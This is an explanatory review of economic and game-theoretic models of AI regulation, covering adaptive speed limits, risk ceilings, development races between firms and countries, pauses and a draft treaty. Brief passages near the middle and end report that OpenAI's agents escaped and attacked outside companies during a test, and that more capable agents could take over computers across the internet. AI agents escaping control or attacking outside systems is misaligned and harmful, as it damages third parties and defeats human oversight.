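A regulator may not know how quickly it will learn, and the company it regulates may know more than it does. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule that gives society the best worst-case result across everything the company might learn. That rule lets the company do research and development up to a fixed limit, with no tax that rises with the amount it does, and forbids it from going further.

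Below the limit, the company can still respond to what it discovers. The limit protects against a company that keeps going for bad reasons. In the worst case, each step without bad news makes the company a little more optimistic, so it keeps taking steps that are bad for society. Without the right limit, the losses can be arbitrarily large.

If the regulator also learns, it should adjust the limit, raising it if the evidence from more research seems worth the risk and lowering it if the technology looks more dangerous. In the 2025 version, Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an "adaptive sandbox" and show that it does better than other rules with the same worst-case guarantee.

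Koh and Sanguanmoo's next paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), includes learning both by scaling up a technology and by waiting. In each period, a company chooses how far to scale up the technology, which is either good or bad. Greater scale increases the benefit if it is good and the harm if it is bad, and nobody can reverse an increase in scale. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it may care less about harm than society does or gain more from success.

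The rule that performs best in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company can scale up in each period. To set the cap, the regulator works out how far it would scale up if it controlled the technology itself, with only the information it has. For example, if it would choose 10 units of scale this year, and 30 next year if tests go well, this year's cap is 10. The company pays no tax below the cap.

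The proof has two parts:

- The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. In that case, no rule can do better than the regulator's own plan, so no rule can guarantee more than that plan achieves.
- The company might know more and choose to stay below the cap. Because it is more willing to take risks than society is, anything that makes it hold back is a good enough reason for society to hold back too. Its caution therefore can't make the result worse than the regulator's plan.

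The second result is about whether the regulator will keep its word. A regulator might announce a tax or a ban and later prefer to drop it, and a company that expects this may ignore the announcement. Among rules with the full worst-case guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace, provided the number of possible scales is finite.

The speed limit can also account for safety research that makes a bad technology good. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that this is harder at larger scales, so going slowly gives both more information and more time to fix problems. They give no estimates for AI, so their results support a type of rule but not a particular speed. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped, they wrote that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments now looked premature, because more powerful systems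 had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a lot.

### Promising both a risk ceiling and a deadline

The previous models are about uncertainty over how dangerous AI is. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan studies a regulator that doesn't know how quickly safety research reduces the danger. Before it finds out, the regulator wants to promise both a risk ceiling, which limits the chance of catastrophe in any month, and a deadline, which limits how late any level of capability can arrive. The deadline stands in for a lead over a rival, which the model does not include.

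Gan uses the same 18-month scenario as before, with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The ceiling on the hazard rate is 4.9% a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies, which is close to the 1% per company that the AI Futures Project gives as an example. Each level of capability may arrive at most 12 months late, so development can take at most 30 months.

Simple arithmetic shows when the two promises conflict:

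1. Without any safety research, the final model would have a hazard rate about 57 times the ceiling. Research must therefore halve the danger about 5.8 times.
2. If research is as productive as Gan's central assumption and receives all the company's compute, each halving takes 2.9 months. Meeting the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months.
3. If research is less productive, the minimum time is 17.2 months divided by its relative productivity. At 57% of the central value, this reaches 30 months. Below 57%, no policy can keep both promises.

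This test is generous, because a company that used all its compute for safety would never build the final model. Gan therefore looks for a practical policy, in which the company first uses all its compute for safety research for a year. It then develops AI at the original pace, which by then takes only an eighth of its compute, and uses the rest for safety.

| Lowest productivity the regulator must allow for, compared with the central value | Can it keep both promises? | Chance of catastrophe at that productivity | Loss of services to customers over five years |
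| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 57% | No | | |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown | | |
| 69% | Yes, with a year of safety research first | 8% | 13% |
| 100% | Yes, with 7.5 months of safety research first | 8% | 4.1% |

Evidence about the productivity of safety research is therefore valuable even if it doesn't make AI safer. A regulator that could rule out values below 100% would spare customers more than two thirds of the loss. The strict policy is also more severe at first than the five-year figures suggest. Customers get no AI services from these companies for 30 months, and the five-year loss looks small only because growing compute makes later services so much more valuable.

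The result depends on early safety research remaining useful for later models. If half of this knowledge is obsolete by the end, the year-long policy needs research to be 107% as productive as the central assumption. A lower starting risk doesn't change the 57% and 69% limits if the regulator tightens the ceiling in proportion.

A ceiling on monthly risk also does little to limit total risk. If the hazard rate stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. The policies in the table do much better because they stay far below the ceiling most of the time.

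This weakness matters most when safety research is unproductive. Gan tests a rule that slows development just enough to stay under the ceiling. If research is a quarter as productive as assumed, this rule delays AI by 52 months and raises the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, because people live with dangerous models for much longer. A 12-month pause with extra safety research lowers that chance by about 20 points. Both results adjust how dangerous AI is so that the risk stays at 75% when AI is developed at full speed. If research is half as productive as assumed, the rule raises the risk by about 7 points with this adjustment but lowers it by 5 points without the adjustment.

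### What this means for pauses, thresholds and deadlines

Only Gan studies a fixed pause, a risk threshold and a deadline together. The other entries in this table are inferences from the models' results.

| Model | Fixed pause | Risk threshold | Deadline for ending restrictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Too blunt, because safer sectors should start years before dangerous ones | Each sector starts once its expected damage is low enough | Harmful if it makes a sector start too early |
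| Gans | Teaches nothing about harms that appear only in use | Hard to apply to those harms before use begins | Leaves the regulator to make the same choice later with no more evidence |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Right only while the evidence favours no increase in scale | The cap changes with the regulator's estimate of the danger | Harmful if it raises the cap regardless of the evidence |
| Gan | Makes the delay predictable but not the risk | Limits monthly risk but not the delay | Compatible with a threshold only if safety research is productive enough |

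None of these models includes the political downsides of enforcement. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the government can tax firms or close sectors to AI without gaining any power it could abuse. Gan assumes that companies obey and that regulators can measure the risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them.

This omission is especially important for adaptive rules, because officials must keep deciding what the evidence means. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator would have no reason to abandon their speed limit, but they assume the regulator wants what is best for society. A government that wanted to keep its powers could exaggerate the danger and refuse to raise the limit.

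The two-period example can give a rough idea of how much political risk would cancel the benefit of a delay, although this calculation does not appear in any of the sources. Waiting was worth 8, compared with 4 for starting at once. If waiting might lead to a permanent ban worth 0, it is still the better choice as long as the chance of a ban is below 50%. If it might instead lead to an authoritarian outcome with a net loss of 30, the same as from harmful AI, the chance of that outcome must be below about 10.5%.

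## What happens when rivals keep building

The models of learning assume a regulator with power over everyone who could build the technology. A real law binds only companies in its jurisdiction, so a rival elsewhere can keep building. The country that slows down can then delay the technology only by the length of its lead. If it waits longer, the rival finishes first, and that rival may be less careful, authoritarian or both.

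### The leader's margin

A leader can pause for longer than the length of its lead before a rival catches up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower that starts six months behind takes 12 months to catch a paused leader. At first, it gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. This learning closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap shrinks. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

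Even a one-year wait would cut a 20% risk only to 18% in Binder's model, where the best wait for that risk is 29 years. If safety research were as productive as Gan assumes, the same year would cut the risk to about 7%. Neither Binder nor Gan makes this comparison.

Slowing down also shrinks the leader's margin, though less quickly than stopping. A leader that advances more slowly than the follower does through its own research will be overtaken unless it finishes first. Even if the leader stays ahead, the follower will need less time to catch up later.

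Some national rules can therefore make the world less safe. Gan finds that when the follower races, a monthly risk ceiling lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the global chance. The ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous stage. A rule that spreads the delay more evenly is less prone to this problem. A government can also extend its lead by slowing the follower's research or limiting what the follower learns from the leader.

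### Giving up safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race in which AI developers choose how much safety to give up for speed. A simple version with two developers shows how this works.

Each developer chooses a level of safety, *s*, which is the probability that its AI is safe if it wins. Each percentage point of safety reduces its speed by one point, and the leader starts *d* points ahead. A developer values its own safe victory at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and its rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, so *e* is how much less it values a safe victory by its rival than its own.

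To overtake the leader, the follower must choose a safety level just below *s* − *d*, which gives it an expected value of about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It prefers to overtake when *s* is above *d*/*e*, so when *e* is between *d* and 1:

**Highest safety the leader can afford = *d*/*e***

Suppose the leader is 30 points ahead. If each side thinks the other's victory is as bad as a catastrophe, *e* is 1. The leader can then make its AI only 30% safe if it wants to win, which leaves a 70% chance of catastrophe. If *e* is 0.5, it can make its AI 60% safe. If *e* is 0.3 or less, it can make its AI completely safe and still win. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026, draft) similarly finds that a team with a large enough lead may be able to choose the level of safety that is best for society and still finish first.

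Now suppose that *e* is 0.5 and a law binds only the leader. If the law requires 60% safety, the leader still wins the race. If it requires 70%, the follower can win with just under 40% safety, so the chance of catastrophe rises from 40% to about 60%. A law that bound both developers could require complete safety without changing who wins.

Governments could make the same trade-off as these developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable.

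### Companies that race for a prize

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model firms that split limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of doom, which would hurt every firm. In equilibrium, when more firms compete, a larger share of the market's resources goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

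Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

The critical size also affects which regulation helps. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because each firm has more to put into safety. In such a market, a limit on computing power could delay AGI but raise the risk of doom. Above the critical size, more resources increase the risk, so a limit makes AGI safer.

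Three other policies can help in some conditions: mergers, a cautious government project, and a firm's credible commitment to go slowly, which leads its rivals to slow down as well. Mergers and a government project would also leave AGI in fewer hands, but the model doesn't include the authoritarian risk this could create.

More competitors don't always make a race worse. An earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), models players who may all be destroyed if an unsafe activity passes an unknown threshold. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. In such a race, a law that left out the most reckless developer would do little, however many others it covered.

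*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a numerical model of a race between three companies. Each chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys what all three have at stake.

Acting together, the companies would accept one more month of delay if it lowered the total hazard by 0.0025. A racing company would require a reduction of about 0.083 to accept the same delay, 33 times as much. Impatience accounts for 0.0025 of this. Another 0.005 arises because each company bears only a third of the danger that its speed adds. The remaining 0.075 comes from the company's fear of losing the prize.

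| Who is under the rule | Share of compute for capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company | 0.06% for that company, 35% for its rivals | About 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
| All three, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| All three, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

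(The 20 months come from Gan's formula, although he does not give the figure.)

When one company holds back, its rivals slow down too, but only partly, and risk falls 27% as much as it would if the same rule bound every company. Holding back slightly can even make rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with the rest of what a company stands to lose.

Safety rules that don't limit speed also achieve less than they seem to. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks for audits but sets no speed limit. If it led every company to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of compute, the companies in Gan's model would race faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. With a common rule on speed as well, the chance would be 4%.

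Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies would choose to spend half their compute on capability research, so the model is not evidence that real companies are this competitive. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still cuts it to 3.8%, but the fear of losing the prize explains less of the race.

### When everyone shares the ruin

It seems natural that a big enough danger would make both sides stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not. Two countries compete to launch AGI, which is aligned with probability *π*. If it is aligned, the first to launch gets a prize worth *P* and the other gets nothing. If it isn't, both suffer a loss of *D*. Launching costs *I*. The expected payoffs are:

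- **Launch first:** *πP* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- **Let the rival launch first:** −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from ruin is the same in both cases, so it cancels out when a country compares them. Launching first is better whenever *P* is above *I*/*π*, no matter how large *D* is. But launching is worth more than 0 only when *P* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region" because countries in it launch even though they expect to lose by doing so.

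For illustration, let *π* be 50%, *P* 100 and *I* 10.

| Loss from ruin (*D*) | You launch first | Your rival launches first | Nobody launches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | −10 | −50 | 0 |
| 200 | −60 | −100 | 0 |

Doubling the loss makes both kinds of launch worse, but launching first is still better by 40. In each row, both countries do best in the last column, which Tan's comparison leaves out.

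Delay has no value here because the rival will launch anyway, and ruin is equally likely whoever launches. In Tan's model, safety research makes AGI safer over time, but a country that waits alone doesn't gain that time because its rival launches. If the rival also waited, *π* would rise for both.

A country that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to race, and both countries can think this. If a country believes its own AGI has a 60% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 50%, then with *D* at 100 this adds 10 to the value of going first. The added value grows with the size of the disaster the country fears.

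In this model, regulation helps if it makes the two countries' payoffs less alike in a catastrophe or more alike in a success. Tan considers requiring a bond that whoever launches an uncertified AGI would forfeit. To remove the suicide region, the bond would have to be 2*D*, twice the loss each country suffers, and Tan concedes that nobody could post that much against global ruin. The countries could instead share the prize, and in the example where *D* is 100, the second country would need about 45% of it. Either solution requires an authority that both countries obey, or an agreement between them.

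Restraint is more feasible in other models. Tan describes one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which two players decide whether to cooperate before a race begins. If the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of being first, mutual restraint becomes stable. Tan's game starts after the race has begun, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that an early agreement is easier to reach than a late one.

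Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two companies that would each stop if the other did. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Amodei both said in January 2026 that they would prefer such a pause. In the model, each further advance brings more profit but may end all profits for both companies. Stopping is permanent and removes the danger of further advances. When the danger is high enough, what the companies do depends on how quickly each sees that the other has stopped:

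- If they see it at once, both stop by a definite point, because each knows that its rival will follow.
- If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain, although neither wants to.

Trust matters as well. If each company thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two companies can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate, *g*, where a company's top speed is 1. There is danger only when the leading AI is ahead of safety. A company's profits grow at rate *α* as its own AI improves and shrink at rate *β* as its rival's does. The result depends on the hazard of racing:

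| Hazard of racing | Equilibrium |
| --- | --- |
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Both race |
| Between the two limits | Both may race, or both may keep pace with safety |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Racing whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace is |

In one example, the limits are 0.5 and 1 and the hazard is 0.9. Both companies would do better if both kept pace with safety. But if the leader slows down and its rival never does, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its current profits, slightly less than the 0.3448 it earns by racing.

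A modest law could be enough between the limits, because each company will hold back if it expects the other to. Below the lower limit, companies want to race whatever they expect their rival to do, so only a rule that forces both to slow down would work. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, since a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Rules that make companies reveal their internal models could therefore slow a race without setting a limit on how fast companies build.

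The outlook may be worse for countries. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper that models the United States and China, finds that cooperation brings the most economic growth but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a first strike to the model makes the rivalry even less stable.

### Should a country race?

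*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, sets out the case for racing before arguing against it. The case rests on four assumptions: AGI is possible soon, whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, a country's security depends on who controls it, and a rival is racing or soon will be. Supporters add that alignment researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing AI would slow safety research too. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival would be at stake. He called the idea of a safety treaty "fanciful", in a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026).

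On this view, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate it with payoffs of 3 each if neither country races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

They reply that these payoffs leave out much of the danger. Racing raises the risk of misaligned AI even for the winner, and a country that fears domination may start a war to prevent it. The first AGI may also not give its owner complete power over others. Racing also makes the rival more likely to race. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but find such certainty implausible.

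Suppose the added danger cuts the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2.5 (an illustrative figure). A country now does better to hold back if its rival does too, since mutual restraint is worth 3. If the rival races, racing is still better as long as it is worth more than 0, the payoff for a country that lets its rival win. Mutual restraint becomes possible, but each government still has to predict what the other will do.

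Some politicians and companies go further and argue that a country should remove safety rules to stay ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) tests three assumptions behind this view.

The first is that extra speed brings a lasting lead. Abiri points out that the gap in test scores between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That doesn't show how many months apart they are, and a lead of a few months could matter greatly if AI was rapidly improving itself. Abiri has stronger support if followers get most of their progress from the leader, as Gan assumes, because a leader that speeds up then also speeds up its rivals.

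The second assumption is that regulation slows innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create electric car companies such as Tesla and BYD. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental rules. It may support audits or liability laws for AI, but it can't support a law meant to delay AGI, because such a law works only if it slows development.

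The third is that deregulation makes a country safer, but Abiri expects it to bring more cyberattacks and disinformation at first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AGI that nobody can control. A national law can't prevent such harms when they are caused by foreign AI, but it can prevent those caused by the country's own companies, which matters most for the country in the lead.

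### How bad is losing, and will the rival respond?

Whether a leading country should hold back depends mostly on how much worse its rival's victory would be than its own, and how likely the rival is to hold back in return. Carlsmith's made-up extinction risks (50% if your country wins the race, 60% if the competitor does and 10% if neither rushes) can show how these two factors combine, although he doesn't combine them himself.

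Let *c* be the chance that the rival holds back if you do, and let *v* be the value of the rival's safe victory, where your own is worth 1. Assume that you win if both hold back and that the rival wins if only you do. Racing is worth 0.5, so holding back is better when

**0.9*c* + 0.4*v*(1 − *c*) > 0.5**

The last column of the table repeats the calculation with lower risks, also illustrative: 20% if you win the race, 25% if the rival wins and 5% if neither rushes.

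| Value of the rival's victory (*v*) | Chance of a matching response needed, Carlsmith's risks | Chance needed, lower risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (as good as your own) | 20% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 74% |
| 0 (as bad as extinction) | 56% | 84% |
| −0.5 (worse than extinction) | 64% | 89% |

People who fear a rival's victory need much more confidence in the rival's response, especially if they think AI is fairly safe. But your own victory is worth 1 only if nobody in your country would use AGI to seize power. If someone might, your victory is worth less, so a rival's victory with some positive value looks less bad by comparison.

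The race models disagree on *c*. Tan in effect sets it at zero, the companies in Gan's model slow down partly, and Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect rivals to follow a credible commitment. A rival may also slow down without choosing to because it has less to copy. According to ChinaTalk, this might happen to Chinese developers.

The table applies only to a delay long enough to lose the lead. A country with a 12-month lead could stop for six months and still be ahead, even if its rival kept building. But it would then have less time to pause later, when its AI might be more dangerous.

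## Company pauses, national rules and treaties compared

A leading company can slow AI down on its own, but only until a competitor catches up. A national government can stop every company within its borders, but not companies abroad. A treaty between countries could last for decades, but it needs the most enforcement and is the hardest to end.

### Three kinds of pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares company pauses, national rules and treaties without giving probabilities. In the first case, a company that reaches AGI ahead of its competitors uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. He finds this relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. If the danger is clear enough, that competitor may stop too, perhaps under government pressure. In a close race, however, the company has little lead to use.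 Bostrom thinks it is unclear which company is ahead now, and that any lead is only a few months.

A government moratorium can last longer, but it brings more risk of bureaucracy, of AI work moving into the military, and of leaders using AI to escape legal limits. Officials who impose a pause for a specific technical reason can lift it once they have dealt with the problem, but politicians would have much less room to do so if a mass movement had made superintelligence taboo. A law could instead allow AGI once it meets a safety standard, which may be better in theory, but Bostrom doubts that anyone could write the standard precisely enough.

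An international ban could avoid some of the military danger if it covered every country's secret and military projects and inspectors could check them. But a tightly enforced ban is the most likely of the three to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. Competition normally stops people from delaying a launch forever, and a single world body would have no competitors. Bostrom adds that the delay could become permanent even if everyone involved is rational. The people in charge are rarely very old or very ill, so they may prefer to wait a few decades, and by then successors with the same preference will have replaced them.

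| | Company spends its lead | National moratorium | International ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of delay | Months | About a year if a close rival keeps building | Years or decades |
| Chance of success | Needs only one company's consent, but gains little time in a close race | Needs a new law and a lead over foreign rivals | Needs the United States and China to agree and to check each other |
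| Authoritarian risk from the pause | Low | Higher, especially if the military is exempt | Less from military exemptions, more from global enforcement |
| Chance of becoming permanent | Very low | Higher, especially after a mass campaign against AI | Highest |

(The entries on length and success also draw on the models and proposals below.)

Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both countries could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. This would gain less time than a ban but would need far less policing.

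### Why a lone leader has about a year

The figure of about a year comes from *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan's model of a leading country and a follower. When the leader stops, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, *a*, and what it learns from the leader closes a fixed fraction, *δ*, of whatever gap is left. If the gap at the start is *G*, the follower catches up after

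**ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months**

With constant speeds, a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time imply that *δ* is about 13%. By the same formula, the follower closes 69% of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. With only its own research, it would need about 30 months to close the whole gap.

Gan takes the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project as an assumption and uses it to set the other numbers. The model shows how a six-month lead could allow a 12-month pause, but it isn't independent evidence that the real figure is 12 months.

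The next table gives the chance that either country causes a catastrophe. It uses Gan's usual scenario, in which a leader at full speed has a 75% chance of causing one. During a pause, the leader moves its capability researchers' compute to safety research.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| Both countries race | 80% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
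| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |
| Both pause for 48 months | 1.5% |

For the first year, an agreement lowers the risk by only two points more than a pause by the leader alone. Its value comes in the second and third years, when a leader pausing alone would already have lost its lead.

These low risks depend on safety research being very productive, as in Gan's other papers. The model also assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI to stop the other's project. If the second country instead finishes too, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, hardly better than a race. The model does not include the political risk of this assumption. A country with AI strong enough to shut down every rival project could probably also use it to rule the rival countries, so the capability that makes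 *m* low here could make *a* high.

### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

In Gan's model, a mutual pause stops research, but the two countries keep adding chips. Compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. The gap between the countries' best models stays the same during the pause, but a secret project that starts later has more compute and closes the gap sooner. Inspectors therefore have less time to find a secret project the longer the pause lasts.

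Whether the agreement survives depends on what each country gains from cheating. In the main example, a country values a mutual pause at 2.5, an open race at 1 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. If inspectors expose the cheating in time, the other country resumes development and both end up in the race. With a probability *p* of timely exposure, the expected value of cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*p*, which is no better than keeping the agreement when *p* is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

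As the time to catch up shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep *p* at 32%, which costs more. The last column below shows the average time inspectors would take to find a secret project, calculated from Gan's monitoring rates.

| Months into the pause | Time a secret project needs to catch up | Slowest average detection that still deters it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months |
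| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with a race, so it will spend at most that much on monitoring. In the example, spending the full amount detects cheating after 18 months on average, which is fast enough to deter it only until month 18.9. After that, deterrence is still possible but requires faster detection, and the countries would rather race than spend more on monitoring.

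Monitoring can deter cheating without catching most of it. At the 32% threshold, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut that rate to 10%, the countries would need about 3.5 times as much monitoring as they are willing to pay for, even on the first day (calculated with Gan's formula).

The date moves a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the main example | When the agreement can hold |
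| --- | --- |
| None | Until month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Until month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart its own programme | Until month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Until month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Until month 25.5 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | Until month 12.4 |
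| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead would be decisive | Never |
| Countries believe the scenario's own risks of catastrophe | From month 6.1 to month 10.4 |

In the last case, an agreement can't work at first because a race would be so dangerous that a country would keep waiting even if it caught another cheating. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

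The example may be too pessimistic in treating overtaking the paused leader as a victory in itself. Even if the follower cheated from the start and the leader waited the full 36 months, the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. A follower that cared only about finishing first would therefore gain nothing from cheating.

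Gan counts the resources used for monitoring but not the loss of secrecy or freedom. The required rate of monitoring roughly doubles over two years, so any authoritarian hazard from inspection would probably grow during the pause too. Since growing compute causes this increase, a treaty could also limit the supply of new chips, but that would give its enforcers even more control over ordinary industry.

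### The 2025 draft treaty

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to prevent superintelligence until people know how to make it safe, have drafted such a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would stop AI development before AGI, potentially for decades. They argue for involving other countries because they estimate that the United States would gain around six months by pausing alone, and that a pause by only the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

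The treaty limits training by the number of calculations it uses:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times that many.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, developers need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²² operations, they need neither.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would reach well beyond the largest companies. Intelligence agencies and police would use sales records, electricity consumption and whistleblowers to look for undeclared chips. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might show what the chips were doing, which would allow more uses with fewer inspections.

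Because algorithms keep improving, the treaty also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the rules harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement. They would use benefits and, if necessary, sanctions to bring in other countries.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up some benefits of AI and the American lead, and could expose sensitive information to inspectors. They also acknowledge that it carries some authoritarian risk, though they think the present course carries more.

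But a treaty only postpones the moment when someone gains the power of an aligned superintelligence. The delay lowers *a* if people use the time to make a seizure of power harder, or if a hurried race would have put AI in worse hands. Meanwhile, each extra year gives someone another chance to abuse the treaty's powers. So their judgement is easier to accept for a ten-year treaty than for a fifty-year one.

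They believe the treaty would work technically if countries adopted it today, but admit that the political will does not exist. Waiting for it is risky, because better algorithms and more widely available chips could make verification impossible, so they propose stages that build up to the full agreement.

### Which strategy suits which circumstances

Not every plan for governing AI relies on a pause. Three broad strategies cover most of the options:

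- **Cooperative development:** national laws and international rules help trustworthy developers stay ahead and spread defensive AI widely.
- **Strategic advantage:** the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies and races to build aligned AI first.
- **Global moratorium:** countries jointly stop AI above a certain level while researchers work on safety.

The best choice depends on how hard alignment is and how soon AI could replace a person in any remote job. The table gives a judgement for each case, assuming all three strategies are possible and otherwise equally attractive.

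| Time available | Alignment is easy | Moderately hard | Very hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development with stronger oversight | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

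If there is plenty of time, ordinary law and research can handle most of the risks. If time is short but alignment is easy, the main dangers are misuse and hostile states, so a strong lead is more valuable. If alignment is very hard, it doesn't matter who wins, because nobody can control what they build.

Authoritarian risk could change several of these entries. Strategic advantage puts the most power in one place, so people who expect a high *a* from it should choose another option even where the table favours it. It is also hard to reverse, because a country that has raced for dominance will struggle to persuade others to cooperate. Cooperative development keeps the most options open, since governments can tighten it into a moratorium or, if cooperation fails, start a national project.

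A serious objection is that nobody knows which cell of the table describes the real world. Mistaking hard alignment for easy could end in extinction, while the opposite mistake would mostly delay the benefits of AI. Weighing all the possibilities would therefore favour a moratorium more often than the table does, especially for someone who expects short timelines or hard alignment.

But a failed moratorium can be as disastrous as misplaced optimism. A country that stops developing AI could lose its lead and then face misaligned AI from elsewhere, which it might have been able to defend against if it had continued. A moratorium is also the hardest of the three options to adopt.

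Invented values for the three possible results show the strength of both points:

| Result | Value if alignment is easy | Value if alignment is hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic advantage | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Successful moratorium | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Failed moratorium | 0.4 | 0.1 |

If there is an 80% chance that alignment is easy, a successful moratorium is still slightly better than strategic advantage (0.78 versus 0.76). But a failed moratorium is worth only 0.34, so an attempt is worthwhile only if it has at least a 95% chance of success. If easy and hard alignment are equally likely, the required chance falls to 60%.

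### Amodei's case for pacing

The dispute of late 2026 is about what to do if time is short. Amodei said in September that he had changed his mind about the speed of AI development because AI had begun to accelerate the development of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies during a test. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

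His plan has three steps, which can overlap. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He calls this pacing and says it doesn't mean stopping training or technical progress.

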